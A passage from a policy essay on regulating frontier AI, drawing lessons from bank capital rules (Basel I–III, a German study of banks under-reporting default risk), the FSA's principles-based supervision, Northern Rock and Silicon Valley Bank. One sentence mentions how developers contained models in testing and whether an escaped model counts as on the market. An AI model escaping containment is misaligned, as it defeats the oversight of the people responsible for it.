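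But a company usually applies a standard to itself before any official does. Under a standard, Nvidia could have argued that cutting the connection speed by a third made the A800 much less useful for training, and officials would have needed evidence to disagree. Rightly or wrongly, OpenAI interpreted its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and New York employers decided for themselves that the city's law on hiring software did not apply to them.

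Favourable judgments can add up without anyone lying. Imagine a developer that estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe by multiplying four numbers:

- the chance that a dangerous group tries to use the model
- the chance that it gets past the filters
- the chance that the model's help makes the difference
- the chance that the attack then succeeds

Suppose a developer calculates a risk by multiplying four numbers, and its best estimates give 1.6%. If the evidence for each number is weak enough that half the value would also be defensible, the developer can halve all four and report 0.1%. An official who questions any one of the numbers will find a reasonable argument for it. Under a bright-line rule, the developer would have to change its AI model, if only slightly, to get the same relief.

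Arbitrage within a standard is also harder to see. Anyone with access to banks' published accounts could plot their sizes and notice the gap above $10 billion. There is no similar way to spot arbitrage in a set of reasonable-sounding risk assessments, so it may seem less common under standards partly because it leaves less evidence. Giving a regulator reserve powers does not solve this by itself. After 2018 the Federal Reserve could still impose the stricter requirements case by case on banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but risk rose in a group that included those banks.

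Standards also give companies a reason to choose who will judge them. Two countries can both require "adequate" safeguards while one enforces the requirement much more strictly, and a local lawyer can tell a company which is more lenient. The AI Act limits this by covering every model sold in the EU, but a company can still develop and use a model elsewhere without selling it there. Brookings describes another possible route in California's law, which lets companies meet comparable federal standards instead of filing the same material twice. If Congress imposed a vague duty and a lenient agency enforced it, companies would have good reason to argue that it was comparable.

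Regulators could look for favourable judgments much as economists looked for bunching. They could give outside assessors the evidence, but not the conclusions, from a sample of developers' risk assessments and ask for independent estimates. Honest disagreement would put some developers' figures above the assessors' and some below. If nearly all were below, and especially if many fell just within the level of risk the developer had called acceptable, regulators would have evidence that developers were shading their judgments. They could then, for example, adopt a rule that adjusts every developer's estimate upwards.

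## Bank capital rules from fixed weights to banks' own models and back

Bank regulators have long experience of basing legal duties on companies' estimates of their own risks. In 1988 an international agreement set banks' capital requirements using a handful of fixed percentages. From 2007 large banks could use their own statistical models instead. After the financial crisis, regulators agreed to limit how far those models could reduce a bank's required capital. The EU and the United States are now reconsidering parts of that post-crisis agreement.

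### What capital does

Suppose a bank lends 100, of which 92 is borrowed, mostly from depositors, and 8 comes from its shareholders. That 8 is the bank's capital. The bank has lent it out with the rest, so it is not a cash reserve, but its size determines who loses money when borrowers fail to repay. If the bank loses 5, the shareholders' stake falls to 3 and the bank can still pay everyone it owes. If the shareholders had put in only 4 and the bank had borrowed 96, the same loss would leave it with 95 of loans and 96 of debts.

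Shareholders often prefer less capital. If the lending earns 1 a year after all costs, they get a return of 12.5% on capital of 8 but 25% on capital of 4. They also do not bear the whole cost of a failure, since deposit insurance or a government rescue may cover part of it. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

### Basel I and its five weights

The 1988 agreement, Basel I, takes its name from the Swiss city where the committee of supervisors that wrote it meets. It sorted assets into broad categories and gave each a risk weight, the percentage of an asset's value that counts towards the requirement:

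required capital = amount × risk weight × 8%

An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed 8 of capital to lend 100. The agreement used only five weights, from 0 to 100%. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, points out that the whole agreement took up 30 pages and that anyone could calculate a bank's ratio with pen and paper.

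Companies with the same weight could differ greatly in risk. If a solid manufacturer will pay 4% interest on a loan and a struggling one will pay 9%, but both loans require 8 of capital, a bank that wants the most income from its capital has a reason to choose the struggling firm. The weight was over-inclusive for safe companies and under-inclusive for risky ones. Haldane and Madouros recount that during the 1990s people increasingly questioned these blunt categories, while banks exploited them.

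### Basel II and the banks' own models

Regulators first let banks use internal models in 1996, for the risk of losses on traded assets. Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended the idea to ordinary lending. A bank could estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a fixed formula turned that probability into a risk weight. If the weight was 40%, lending 100 required only 3.2 of capital, so the 8 of capital that had supported 100 of lending could now support 250.

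This was a sensible response to Basel I's faults, because banks could now hold less capital against a loan to a safe company than against a loan to a risky one. Regulators also set the formula so that banks using their own models would need slightly less capital on average, to reward them for investing in better risk management.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the checks on banks' own estimates in Germany. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined the model before approving it. The bank then had to compare its estimates with actual defaults every year. It had to move whole portfolios to the model-based method rather than pick individual loans, and it could not move them back.

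But small changes in an estimate could save a bank a lot of capital, especially on loans to the safest borrowers, where the formula was steepest. An earlier draft of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) reports that cutting a borrower's estimated default probability from 1% to 0.5% lowered its risk weight by about 30 percentage points, which saved capital equal to 2.4% of the loan. Cutting the estimate from 3% to 2.5% saved only about 0.6%.

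### One firm, two banks, two estimates

German banks moved their portfolios to the model-based method one at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Behn and his co-authors used this delay as a natural experiment. A company might have loans from two large banks, only one of which has moved its loan to the new method. For that bank, a low estimate of the chance that the company will default within a year reduces its capital requirement. The other bank is still waiting for approval and must also report an estimate, but the estimate does not affect its requirement. Both banks are estimating the same probability, so their estimates should be similar.

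The researchers examined the central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the records had adopted the model-based method, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans. For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected the capital requirement. For a mid-range estimate, correcting an error of that size would raise the requirement from €5.20 to between €5.90 and €6.10 per €100 of unsecured lending.

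The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. The 2015 draft puts the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is large relative to the average estimate of 1.8%. The same banks' estimates for loans awaiting approval roughly matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high over the next four years. This suggests that the shortfall wasn't simply due to the German recession at the start of the period, which could have made even honestly built models underestimate defaults because they are based on past data.

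The errors were largest where low estimates saved the most capital. The table uses figures from the 2021 version and divides the model-based loans into four equal groups by the banks' own estimates.

| Loans, by the bank's own estimate | Actual default rate compared with the estimate | Capital per 100 of unsecured lending, from estimates | Capital per 100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
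| Safest quarter | About 9 times as high | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Riskiest quarter | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Honest mistakes could explain some of the gap in the top row, because sorting loans by a bank's estimates puts those it was accidentally too optimistic about into the safest group. But the riskiest group should then show the opposite error, and defaults exceeded the estimates there too. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have required the banks to hold €34.7 billion (76%) more capital against the unsecured part of these loans. About €24 billion of the increase came from the loans that looked safest.

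Banks with little capital to spare reported lower default probabilities for the same firms than better-capitalised banks did. So did banks that earned more of their income from lending, to which the capital requirement mattered more. But the larger of the 45 banks understated default probabilities less. They may have had other ways to reduce their requirements.

### Did the banks know?

The interest rates suggest that they did. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans under the model-based method and 7.9% on their other loans, and the difference also appeared when the researchers compared loans to the same firm in the same year. A bank that believed a borrower was safer would normally charge it less. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on default estimates, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for fewer than 12,000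 yearly observations. A bank with little competition might also charge a safe borrower a high rate.

A more innocent explanation is that the loans went to the banks with the most optimistic estimates. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's default probability at 0.8%, 1% and 1.2%, and the true figure is 1%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it may offer the best terms and get the loan. Only its estimate then enters the records. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but it fits poorly with the higher interest rates, since a bank that won the loan through better terms would normally charge less. Even if every bank was honest, the capital requirement would still have been too low.

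The problem was mostly in new loans. The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing borrowers, which supervisors would have noticed. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before it. One possibility is that loan officers left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. The information going into the approved model could then become less reliable without any change to the model itself.

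Supervisors were badly placed to notice this. Many banks had more than 100 models each, and supervisors assessed each model separately, with too few defaults per model to prove a pattern. They also did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues consider whether banks had captured their supervisors, but their evidence fits equally well with supervisors being overwhelmed. Either way, approval in advance and annual checks did not stop the estimates from drifting in the banks' favour.

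Giving banks more discretion seems to have made risk weights less accurate. Under the simpler version of the method, a bank estimated only the borrower's chance of default and regulators fixed the other inputs. Under the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that it would lose. Loans under the advanced version tended to have lower risk weights but higher losses and interest rates. This undermines the argument that the models failed because regulators had made them too rigid. But the evidence is mainly a comparison of averages, and the differences were often not statistically significant in the strictest tests. From 2010 to 2012, estimates of default probability were less accurate under the simpler version, perhaps because banks using the advanced version could reduce their capital requirements in other ways.

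The new method also helped large banks at the expense of small ones, which could not afford to build the models. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Some of that extra lending may have been useful to the economy, but the research does not weigh this benefit against the lower capital.

### How the findings changed before publication

The study's conclusions became more careful between the 2015 draft and the published article. The draft claimed to be the first paper to demonstrate that the reform had increased banks' credit risk. The abstract of *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) says instead that banks "optimized" the rules to lower their requirements and systematically under-reported risk. These claims differ because a bank can understate the risk of its loans without making riskier loans than before. The evidence for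 under-reporting is much stronger than the evidence for increased credit risk.

Some of the figures also shrank. Estimates were 22% to 45% lower under the model-based method in the draft, but 22% to 29% lower in the 2021 version. The draft also compared the models' risk weights with the fixed weights on other loans, although regulators had intended the models to produce slightly lower weights. The later version removes this intended discount by running the other loans through the same formula. In 2015 the researchers doubted that Basel III, which added more rules, would make banks safer, but by 2021 they saw their results as support for its limits on banks' discretion.

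### Basel III's two backstops

Basel III, first agreed in 2010, kept internal models but added a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without weighting them for risk. The minimum ratio is 3%, so a bank with 100 in loans needs at least 3 in capital, whatever risk weights its models produce. A later part of the agreement added an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would produce. The next table applies each method to a bank with only ordinary company loans, which have a standard weight of 100%.

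| Method | Calculation | Capital for 100 of lending |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 100 × 100% × 8% | 8.0 |
| Internal model with a 40% weight | 100 × 40% × 8% | 3.2 |
| Leverage ratio | 100 × 3% | 3.0 |
| Output floor | 100 × 72.5% × 8% | 5.8 |

Without the output floor, this bank would need 3.2, because its model requires slightly more than the leverage ratio does. If the model's average weight fell to 30%, the risk-based requirement would be only 2.4 and the bank would have to meet the leverage ratio's 3 instead. The two are equal when 8% × the average weight = 3%, which gives a weight of 37.5%. Below that, improving the model's answer saves the bank nothing. (Real banks must also hold extra buffers on top of these minimums, which move the crossing point.)

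The output floor takes effect much sooner. A bank can still use its model to distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones, but the total discount cannot exceed 27.5%. The floor is therefore a bright-line rule that limits how far the bank's own judgment can lower its capital requirement.

Even so, neither backstop would necessarily have corrected the under-reporting in Germany. The average risk weight was 49% on model-based loans and 61.6% on the same banks' other loans, which had about as much collateral. The model-based weights were about 80% of the standard ones, above the 72.5% floor. The 49% average was also above 37.5%, the level below which the leverage ratio becomes the stricter limit. The comparison is rough because both limits apply to a whole bank, including mortgages and government bonds with lower weights. But it suggests that the backstops are better at stopping extreme results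 than at correcting a moderate bias that many banks share.

### The unfinished return to fixed weights

The EU is phasing in the output floor. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reported that the full floor, due by 2033, would raise banks' risk charges by an average of 8%. An extra €500 billion of risk-weighted assets would require about €40 billion of capital at the basic 8% rate. By November 2026 the debate had turned to how the EU might weaken the floor. According to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the temporary exemptions permanent would produce the largest cut in requirements by 2033, while changes to the treatment of traded assets would help some banks and hurt others.

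On 1 December a senior French regulator called for reform of the output floor. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports the argument that supervisors have already dealt with unjustified differences in risk weights by reviewing and repairing banks' models. The German study cannot refute this, because its data end in 2012. Repeating the study with recent loans would be a good test, and European supervisors would be wise to see the results before they weaken the floor.

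Wilkes (2026) explains in *Europe's next chore* that American regulators have rejected the floor, leaving the EU with difficult decisions about its own version. A country that did not let banks use their own models would have no need for a floor, so rejecting it need not mean trusting those models. Each American proposal has nevertheless been milder than the last. A 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected banks, and a 2024 revision by 9% for the largest banks. Three agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal in March 2026 and issued new ones, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The Federal Reserve's head of supervision said on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge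 Framework*.

In November, UK banks were still estimating how Basel 3.1, the UK version, would affect them. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, found that higher risk-weighted assets could offset some of the relief Barclays gets elsewhere in its requirements, while Lloyds expected to benefit twice.

More than a decade after regulators agreed on the core of Basel III, its rules are still unfinished in some of the main financial centres. Detailed international rules for AI could easily take as long, and by then the models they were written for would be long out of date.

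### Haldane's case for simple rules

Haldane and Madouros argue that when nobody knows the probabilities, regulators of the financial system should look for a few robust rules of thumb, whereas the usual argument is that a complicated activity needs complicated rules. They compare this to a dog catching a frisbee, which it can do without knowing any physics by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant.

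The statistical part of the argument is about over-fitting, which happens when a model is fitted to accidents in its data as well as to lasting patterns. A model with many adjustable numbers can match past data very closely and still predict poorly. Haldane and Madouros cite a study of investment in which dividing money equally among assets did better than a sophisticated method unless the investor had about 250 years of data. A typical credit risk model has 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to include one full cycle of boom and crisis. Yet the number of calculations behind a large bank's capital requirement has risen from fewer than ten under Basel I to several million.

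They also tested the idea on American banks. They used random samples of 100 banks to build a model that predicted failure from five indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity. When they tried it on thousands of other banks, it did worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. With samples of 1,000 banks it beat that guess, but it still did worse than a model using liquidity alone.

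Complicated rules also need more people to apply them. Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 in 2011. Haldane and Madouros argue that a long rulebook can make even experienced supervisors defensive, much as doctors who fear lawsuits may order unnecessary treatment. They therefore don't want regulators to check numbers mechanically, and they accept that simple rules rely on experienced people to choose the right rules.

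That choice is the weak point when the argument is applied to AI. Researchers could discover that liquidity was a good indicator because 442 American banks in their data had failed. Nobody has a similar list of AI catastrophes to use in working out whether training compute, research spending or a test score is the best single warning. Uncertainty is a reason to distrust an elaborate estimate of catastrophic risk, but regulators still need some other basis for choosing a simple rule.

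### Do simple ratios predict failure better?

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 failed or needed government help. Those 37 had entered the crisis with leverage ratios averaging 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Risk-weighted capital ratios, which were supposed to be more informative, did not differ significantly between the two groups. A still simpler measure, the stock-market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the official risk-weighted ratio.

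These results came from unfinished research, which Aikman and colleagues completed in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014). That paper also found that simple indicators often predicted failure in the crisis better than complex ones. Because the two works come from the same project, together they count as one good piece of evidence.

The result reversed for smaller banks. Among 8,500 American banks, most of them small and regional, a low risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure, but a low leverage ratio did not. This is possibly because small banks' risks are easier to measure, so risk weights work as intended. Small banks also rarely had elaborate internal models that they could adjust in their favour.

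Estrella, Park and Peristiani studied earlier American bank failures in *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (2000). They found that simple ratios predicted failure about as well as risk-weighted ones over the next one or two years, but less well over longer periods. The simple ratio is therefore better suited to warning that a bank is close to trouble than to measuring all of its risk.

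### What banks do under a leverage ratio

A ratio that predicts bank failure well may do worse once the law requires banks to meet it. Haldane and Madouros raise this as another possible reason for the American result. The United States already had a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged banks to choose riskier assets. If all banks kept their leverage ratios above the same minimum and some bought many risky loans, the ratio would no longer distinguish safe banks from dangerous ones.

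A leverage ratio can encourage a bank to take more risk. Suppose it is the bank's tightest requirement, and the bank holds 100 of government bonds paying 3%, which require 3 of capital. If the bank sells the bonds and lends the money to weak companies at 9%, it earns three times as much interest and still needs only 3 of capital under the leverage ratio. This is the same problem as under Basel I, except that all assets now share one category. A risk-weighted requirement would stop the bank, because the company loans would need 8 of capital under the standard weights.

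The two requirements therefore complement each other, because the leverage ratio limits what a bank can gain by understating risk and the risk weights limit what it can gain by taking more risk. The evidence from large banks supports adding a leverage ratio but gives little reason to abolish risk weights.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The German study is evidence about letting a firm measure its own risk when a lower figure saves it money. It does not directly compare rules with standards, because Basel II's model-based method was itself a detailed set of rules. Regulators fixed the definition of default, the formula and the 8%, and the bank supplied the measurements. Under a pure standard, such as a duty to hold "adequate" capital, a supervisor could reject a bank's capital as too low even if every calculation followed the formula. The study fits with Glaeser and Shleifer's argument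 that crude rules can work better where enforcement is weak.

The closest counterpart in AI is a fixed capability threshold that the developer applies using its own tests. If a higher score means months of delay, the developer has a similar reason to choose gentle tests or leave out unfavourable information. The comparison is weaker when a regulator examines the developer's evidence and reaches its own conclusion. AI regulators also have more time for each model than the German supervisors did, because a few developers release a few dozen major models a year, while the supervisors had hundreds of banking models to review.

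But they would find it much harder to catch an optimistic estimate. If a bank predicts that 6 of its 10,000 loans (0.06%) will default within a year and 53 do, the error is clear by the end of that year. A developer could understate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe just as badly, but catastrophes are so rare that ten years without one would do little to reveal the mistake.

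## Principles-based and judgment-based bank supervision

Bank supervisors check capital, but they also judge whether a bank's managers understand its risks, and can demand changes if the managers do not. In the mid-2000s the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator, set broad principles and trusted firms to do much of this judging themselves. It changed its approach after the bank Northern Rock collapsed in 2007. American supervisors worked with far more detailed rules and also had failures, most recently Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

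### The FSA's principles

The FSA had eleven short Principles for Businesses. Principle 2 required a firm to act with due care and diligence, and Principle 3 required it to organise its affairs responsibly and manage its risks adequately. Principle 6 required it to pay due regard to its customers' interests and "treat them fairly".

*Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) compares Principle 6 with an invented bright-line rule that a broker must carry out any order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A broker could obey the rule by rushing an order when waiting would have served the customer better, or escape it by combining several small orders into a large one. Principle 6 would cover both cases. But it gives the broker certainty only if the broker and the FSA agree about what is fair, and working that out can take as much effort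 as following a long rule.

The FSA never regulated by the Principles alone, because it also had a rulebook of several thousand pages. In April 2007 it announced that it would rely more on the Principles. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation* (2007) quotes the FSA's chief executive, John Tiner, arguing that outcome-focused principles last longer than rules and leave more room for innovation. The legal scholar Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, lists the FSA's other official reasons, such as the failure of detailed rules to stop firms from selling people unsuitable products. Black adds that London was competing with New York for business.

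The FSA also offered firms an incentive. According to Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*, firms it considered well managed could hope for lighter supervision and possibly lower capital requirements. The FSA therefore combined broad duties with lighter checking, which later made it hard to tell which of the two had caused the damage.

### Punishing conduct that no rule forbade

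The FSA initially assured firms that it would rarely punish anyone solely for breaching a principle. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) reports that 44% of the FSA's enforcement actions in 2007–08 relied only on principles, up from 30% a year earlier.

A case against Citigroup shows why a regulator would want this power. Five of the bank's traders in London built a program that sent sell orders to many European bond markets at the same moment. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days, but nobody had foreseen the strategy, so no rule prohibited it. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million under Principles 2 and 3 and made it give up £9.96 million in profit. Black notes that the FSA could not have acted if its rulebook had contained only specific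 rules.

AI regulators are likely to face similar surprises, and a principle helps with unforeseen conduct only if the law covers the activity. If the EU's AI Act had clearly applied a duty of care to testing, the Commission could have asked how OpenAI and Anthropic contained their models without first arguing over whether an escaped model counts as being on the market.

The FSA's most ambitious use of a principle was its Treating Customers Fairly programme, based on Principle 6. Firms had to show that they considered customers' interests when designing and advertising products, paying sales staff and handling complaints. They also had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales teams. Some firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that their products were suitable. The FSA replied that customers often cannot assess a complicated financial product and may be satisfied with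 one that is wrong for them.

### Black's four types

People who argue about principles-based regulation often mean different things by the term. Black's 2008 paper separates what the rulebook looks like from how officials behave, and distinguishes four types of principles-based regulation.

| Type | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The rulebook puts broad principles above its detailed rules | The FSA's eleven Principles |
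| Substantive | Officials discuss the purpose of a duty with firms, examine their management and judge results | The British Columbia Securities Commission, which worked this way under an older, detailed statute |
| Full | The rulebook contains principles and officials also work in this way | Treating Customers Fairly |
| Polycentric | Trade bodies, advisers or other regulators help to decide what the principles mean | London's junior stock market, where every company must keep an approved adviser |

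By 2010 Black had reclassified the types of principles-based regulation along two separate dimensions: whether the principles exist on paper or in practice, and whether they govern one regulator's dealings with firms or a whole network of organisations.

Two laws with equally vague wording can work very differently. California's SB 53 is close to the formal type, because it does not require officials to discuss with developers whether their approach to a risk is good enough. The EU system could become the full type, because the AI Office can overrule developers' judgments. The Code of Practice also makes the EU system partly polycentric.

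### How principles can defeat their own purpose

Black also describes seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation, several of which would probably affect AI companies.

Principles are supposed to let each firm find its own way to comply, but a firm that does not know what the regulator will accept may copy other firms to be safe. In response to Treating Customers Fairly, a relatively small group of consultants sold broadly similar systems to many firms. AI developers that hired the same few assessors might likewise end up using the same tests, with the same gaps.

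Principles are difficult to enforce well. Firms stop taking them seriously if the regulator never punishes a breach, but demand detailed rules if it punishes every small misjudgment, because they want to know what is allowed. The regulator also needs firms to accept its interpretation, and a reluctant firm can dispute the meaning of "a safe system of work" much more easily than the required size of a fire door.

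Judgment-based duties also rely more on a firm's own compliance staff. This can strengthen a department that already has influence but overload a weak one. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC that Black cites, 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' poor understanding or acceptance of compliance was a significant obstacle. An AI company's safety team could have the same problem, because it is harder to convince a chief executive by arguing that a release may be unreasonable than by pointing to a rule that forbids it.

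A vague duty may even make a firm less ethical. Because the firm might misinterpret the duty, it starts to treat non-compliance as one more business risk. Managers then ask whether they can get away with something instead of whether they should do it. Black's final paradox is that principles can help a regulator and a firm trust each other, but they work only if some trust already exists.

Black's paradoxes are mostly argued from examples rather than measured. When Black wrote, there was no detailed research on how firms had carried out Treating Customers Fairly. Several of the paradoxes also arise under detailed rules, but the full list is still useful to an AI regulator as a set of problems to watch for.

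### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that grew quickly by borrowing from financial markets instead of relying mainly on savers' deposits. In August 2007 it could no longer borrow enough, and in September it suffered the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* blamed the directors first, for a "reckless business model", but also criticised the FSA.

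The Financial Services Authority (FSA) asked its internal auditors to examine how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held no regular meetings with the bank in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in the first eight months of 2007. The five largest retail banks had an average of 43 in those eight months. Five of Northern Rock's seven meetings took place on a single day, and two were by telephone. Responsibility for the bank passed between three heads of department, and until February 2007 it belonged to teams that mainly dealt with insurance companies.

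Pollock's *FSA's many failings* (2008) reports that in February 2006 FSA managers decided Northern Rock's next full review could wait three years, although the supervisory team had proposed two. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) describes this as placing the bank under the lightest form of supervision. Nobody had to give the managers a developed financial analysis, which might have shown how much the bank depended on the markets.

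Staffing was part of the problem. The department that oversaw big banks had lost 20 people in four years while its workload grew. The auditors feared that this had displaced basic work, including on liquidity (a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time). Pollock also reports that the FSA had assumed the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis.

The auditors placed Northern Rock at the "extreme end of the spectrum" of the firms they reviewed, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern*. The FSA's board said better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome, and it reaffirmed its support for principles. The board had an obvious interest in saying so, but its point about the outcome is reasonable. Supervisors who understood the bank's funding could have pressed it to change, but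 nobody can know whether it would have done so in time.

The auditors' findings are weak evidence against broad wording, because the supervisors hardly looked at the bank and their failure did not come from misreading a principle. Some of them also ignored the FSA's own precise instructions, such as the requirement to record important meetings. The auditors found agendas for five of the 2007 meetings but typed notes for only part of one. The managers chose the three-year interval 14 months before the FSA announced its move to more principles-based regulation, which also weakens the case against principles.

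### Sants and "intensive" supervision

In March 2009, after the crisis had spread to much larger banks, Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive since 2007, promised more "intrusive and direct" supervision. In extracts published by the law firm Katten, he said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles" and that people should be "very frightened" of the FSA. The FSA planned to hire 280 more specialists and supervisors by the end of the year, raising its supervisory capacity by 30%.

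The remark about principles is only half right. People without principles also look for loopholes in rules, and the Citigroup case shows that regulators can use a broad duty to catch them when a rule would not. But a broad duty cannot make them report honestly on themselves, so somebody else has to check.

Sants kept all eleven Principles in force, although he said that rules were necessary in some areas, including the regulation of banks' financial soundness. Supervisors had previously checked that a bank had the right committees and reporting lines, and had left business decisions to its managers. The main change was that they were now to make "judgments on the judgments of senior management" and step in before a bad decision did harm. Black reports that the FSA also began interviewing candidates for senior jobs at financial firms. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it conducted 332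 interviews and rejected 25 applicants.

An AI regulator faces the same choice between checking paperwork and checking decisions. It can confirm that a developer has a safety framework, a risk committee and a named person in charge, or it can ask why the developer thinks a particular test environment will contain a particular model, and object if the answer is poor.

### Did principles fail?

Concluding from the British experience that principles do not work requires separating the effect of how the FSA's duties were worded from the effect of how much effort it put into enforcing them. Principles coincided with light enforcement in banking, but not across the whole organisation. Over the same years, with the same rulebook, the FSA supervised sales to ordinary customers closely and the soundness of banks lightly. Black suggests that the FSA's fault may have been that it was "not principles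 based enough", because it never applied the demanding methods of Treating Customers Fairly to the large banks.

Politics explains much of the difference. Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told Parliament that politicians had pressed the regulator to be less intrusive and that officials had relied too much on markets to correct themselves. Customers who had bought bad pensions were voters, and their banks were unlikely to move abroad, while investment banks could threaten to leave London.

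The United States had a much more rule-based system and did no better, but it is a poor test of rules because some of the worst losses began in products and firms that the detailed rules did not cover. The Securities and Exchange Commission had also let the five largest investment banks calculate their capital with their own models, and the seven people it assigned to oversee them went 18 months without completing an inspection. This failure was more like the one at Northern Rock than one caused by overly precise rules.

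Defenders of principles-based regulation blame its failures on weak oversight. They argue that a regulator needs enough staff, its own sources of information and the confidence to disagree with firms, and that without these a broad duty turns into self-regulation. The FSA and the investment banks' overseers both fit this account. But if every failure is attributed to poor implementation, no failure can be evidence against the principles-based approach.

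Lawmakers cannot assume that oversight will be strong, so a fairer test is which kind of duty does less damage when it is weak. The evidence leans towards rules, at least for capital. Canada set fairly strict limits on how much its banks could borrow relative to their capital, and those banks came through the crisis comparatively well. A simple limit still restrains a bank when its supervisor is distracted or under political pressure, whereas a duty to manage risk "adequately" becomes weaker even if nobody changes the law. But Canada is one country, and its banks differed from British and American ones in other ways. Black describes the crisis as a global experiment with many kinds of regulation and concludes that "All of them failed at least once."

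### The Consumer Duty

Britain has since returned to principles for the treatment of customers. In July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two bodies that took over the FSA's work in 2013, introduced its Consumer Duty, a twelfth principle that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. More specific rules support it. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals, and they must meet further requirements on product design, price, information and customer support. A firm's board must review evidence of its customers' results at least once a year.

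That last requirement addresses one weakness of a broad duty, which is that a firm could otherwise declare its products fair and wait for a complaint. An AI law could similarly require a developer's board to review how often the developer's safeguards had failed in use, as well as whether it had followed its framework.

The Duty's effect is hard to measure because the Duty applied to almost all retail firms at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group, and because interest rates were rising sharply. One possible comparison is with products that firms had stopped selling, which the Duty did not cover until July 2024. If complaints or charges improved for current products in the year before that but not for the older ones, that would be some evidence that the Duty worked, though older products differ in other respects. Until somebody separates the Duty's effect from these other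 influences, the Duty is better evidence that regulators still find principles useful than that principles produce better results.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, although its supervisors had met its managers often and found many of its problems. The bank served technology companies, and most of their deposits were far above the deposit insurance limit. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day.

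The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had rated its governance as satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, despite repeated signs of weak risk management. They lowered the rating in 2022 and began preparing a formal agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but it failed before they had finished. They were also planning to downgrade the bank for interest-rate risk.

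Supervisory staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. They had the power to act on their judgment but hesitated to use it because of this pressure. More expertise might have helped them see the danger sooner, but it would not have removed the pressure.

Size thresholds contributed too. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion at the end of 2021. Under the rules in place before Congress and the Fed raised the thresholds, it would have faced stricter liquidity requirements. The review estimated that it would have fallen about 9% short of the liquid assets those rules required in December 2022. The new rules also used average assets over several quarters and gave banks time to adjust, so the Fed would not have put the bank through its first stress test until 2024,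 three years after it passed $100 billion.

The old rules might not have saved the bank, because it was endangered by rising interest rates and the Fed's main stress scenarios at the time assumed that rates would fall in a crisis. But the liquidity requirement would at least have triggered a warning that did not depend on an official's willingness to confront the bank. Frontier AI developers can also outgrow their supervision quickly. A law that averages several years of revenue or gives a long grace period could leave a developer under light duties while its models became much more capable.

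### Narrowing what American supervisors may judge

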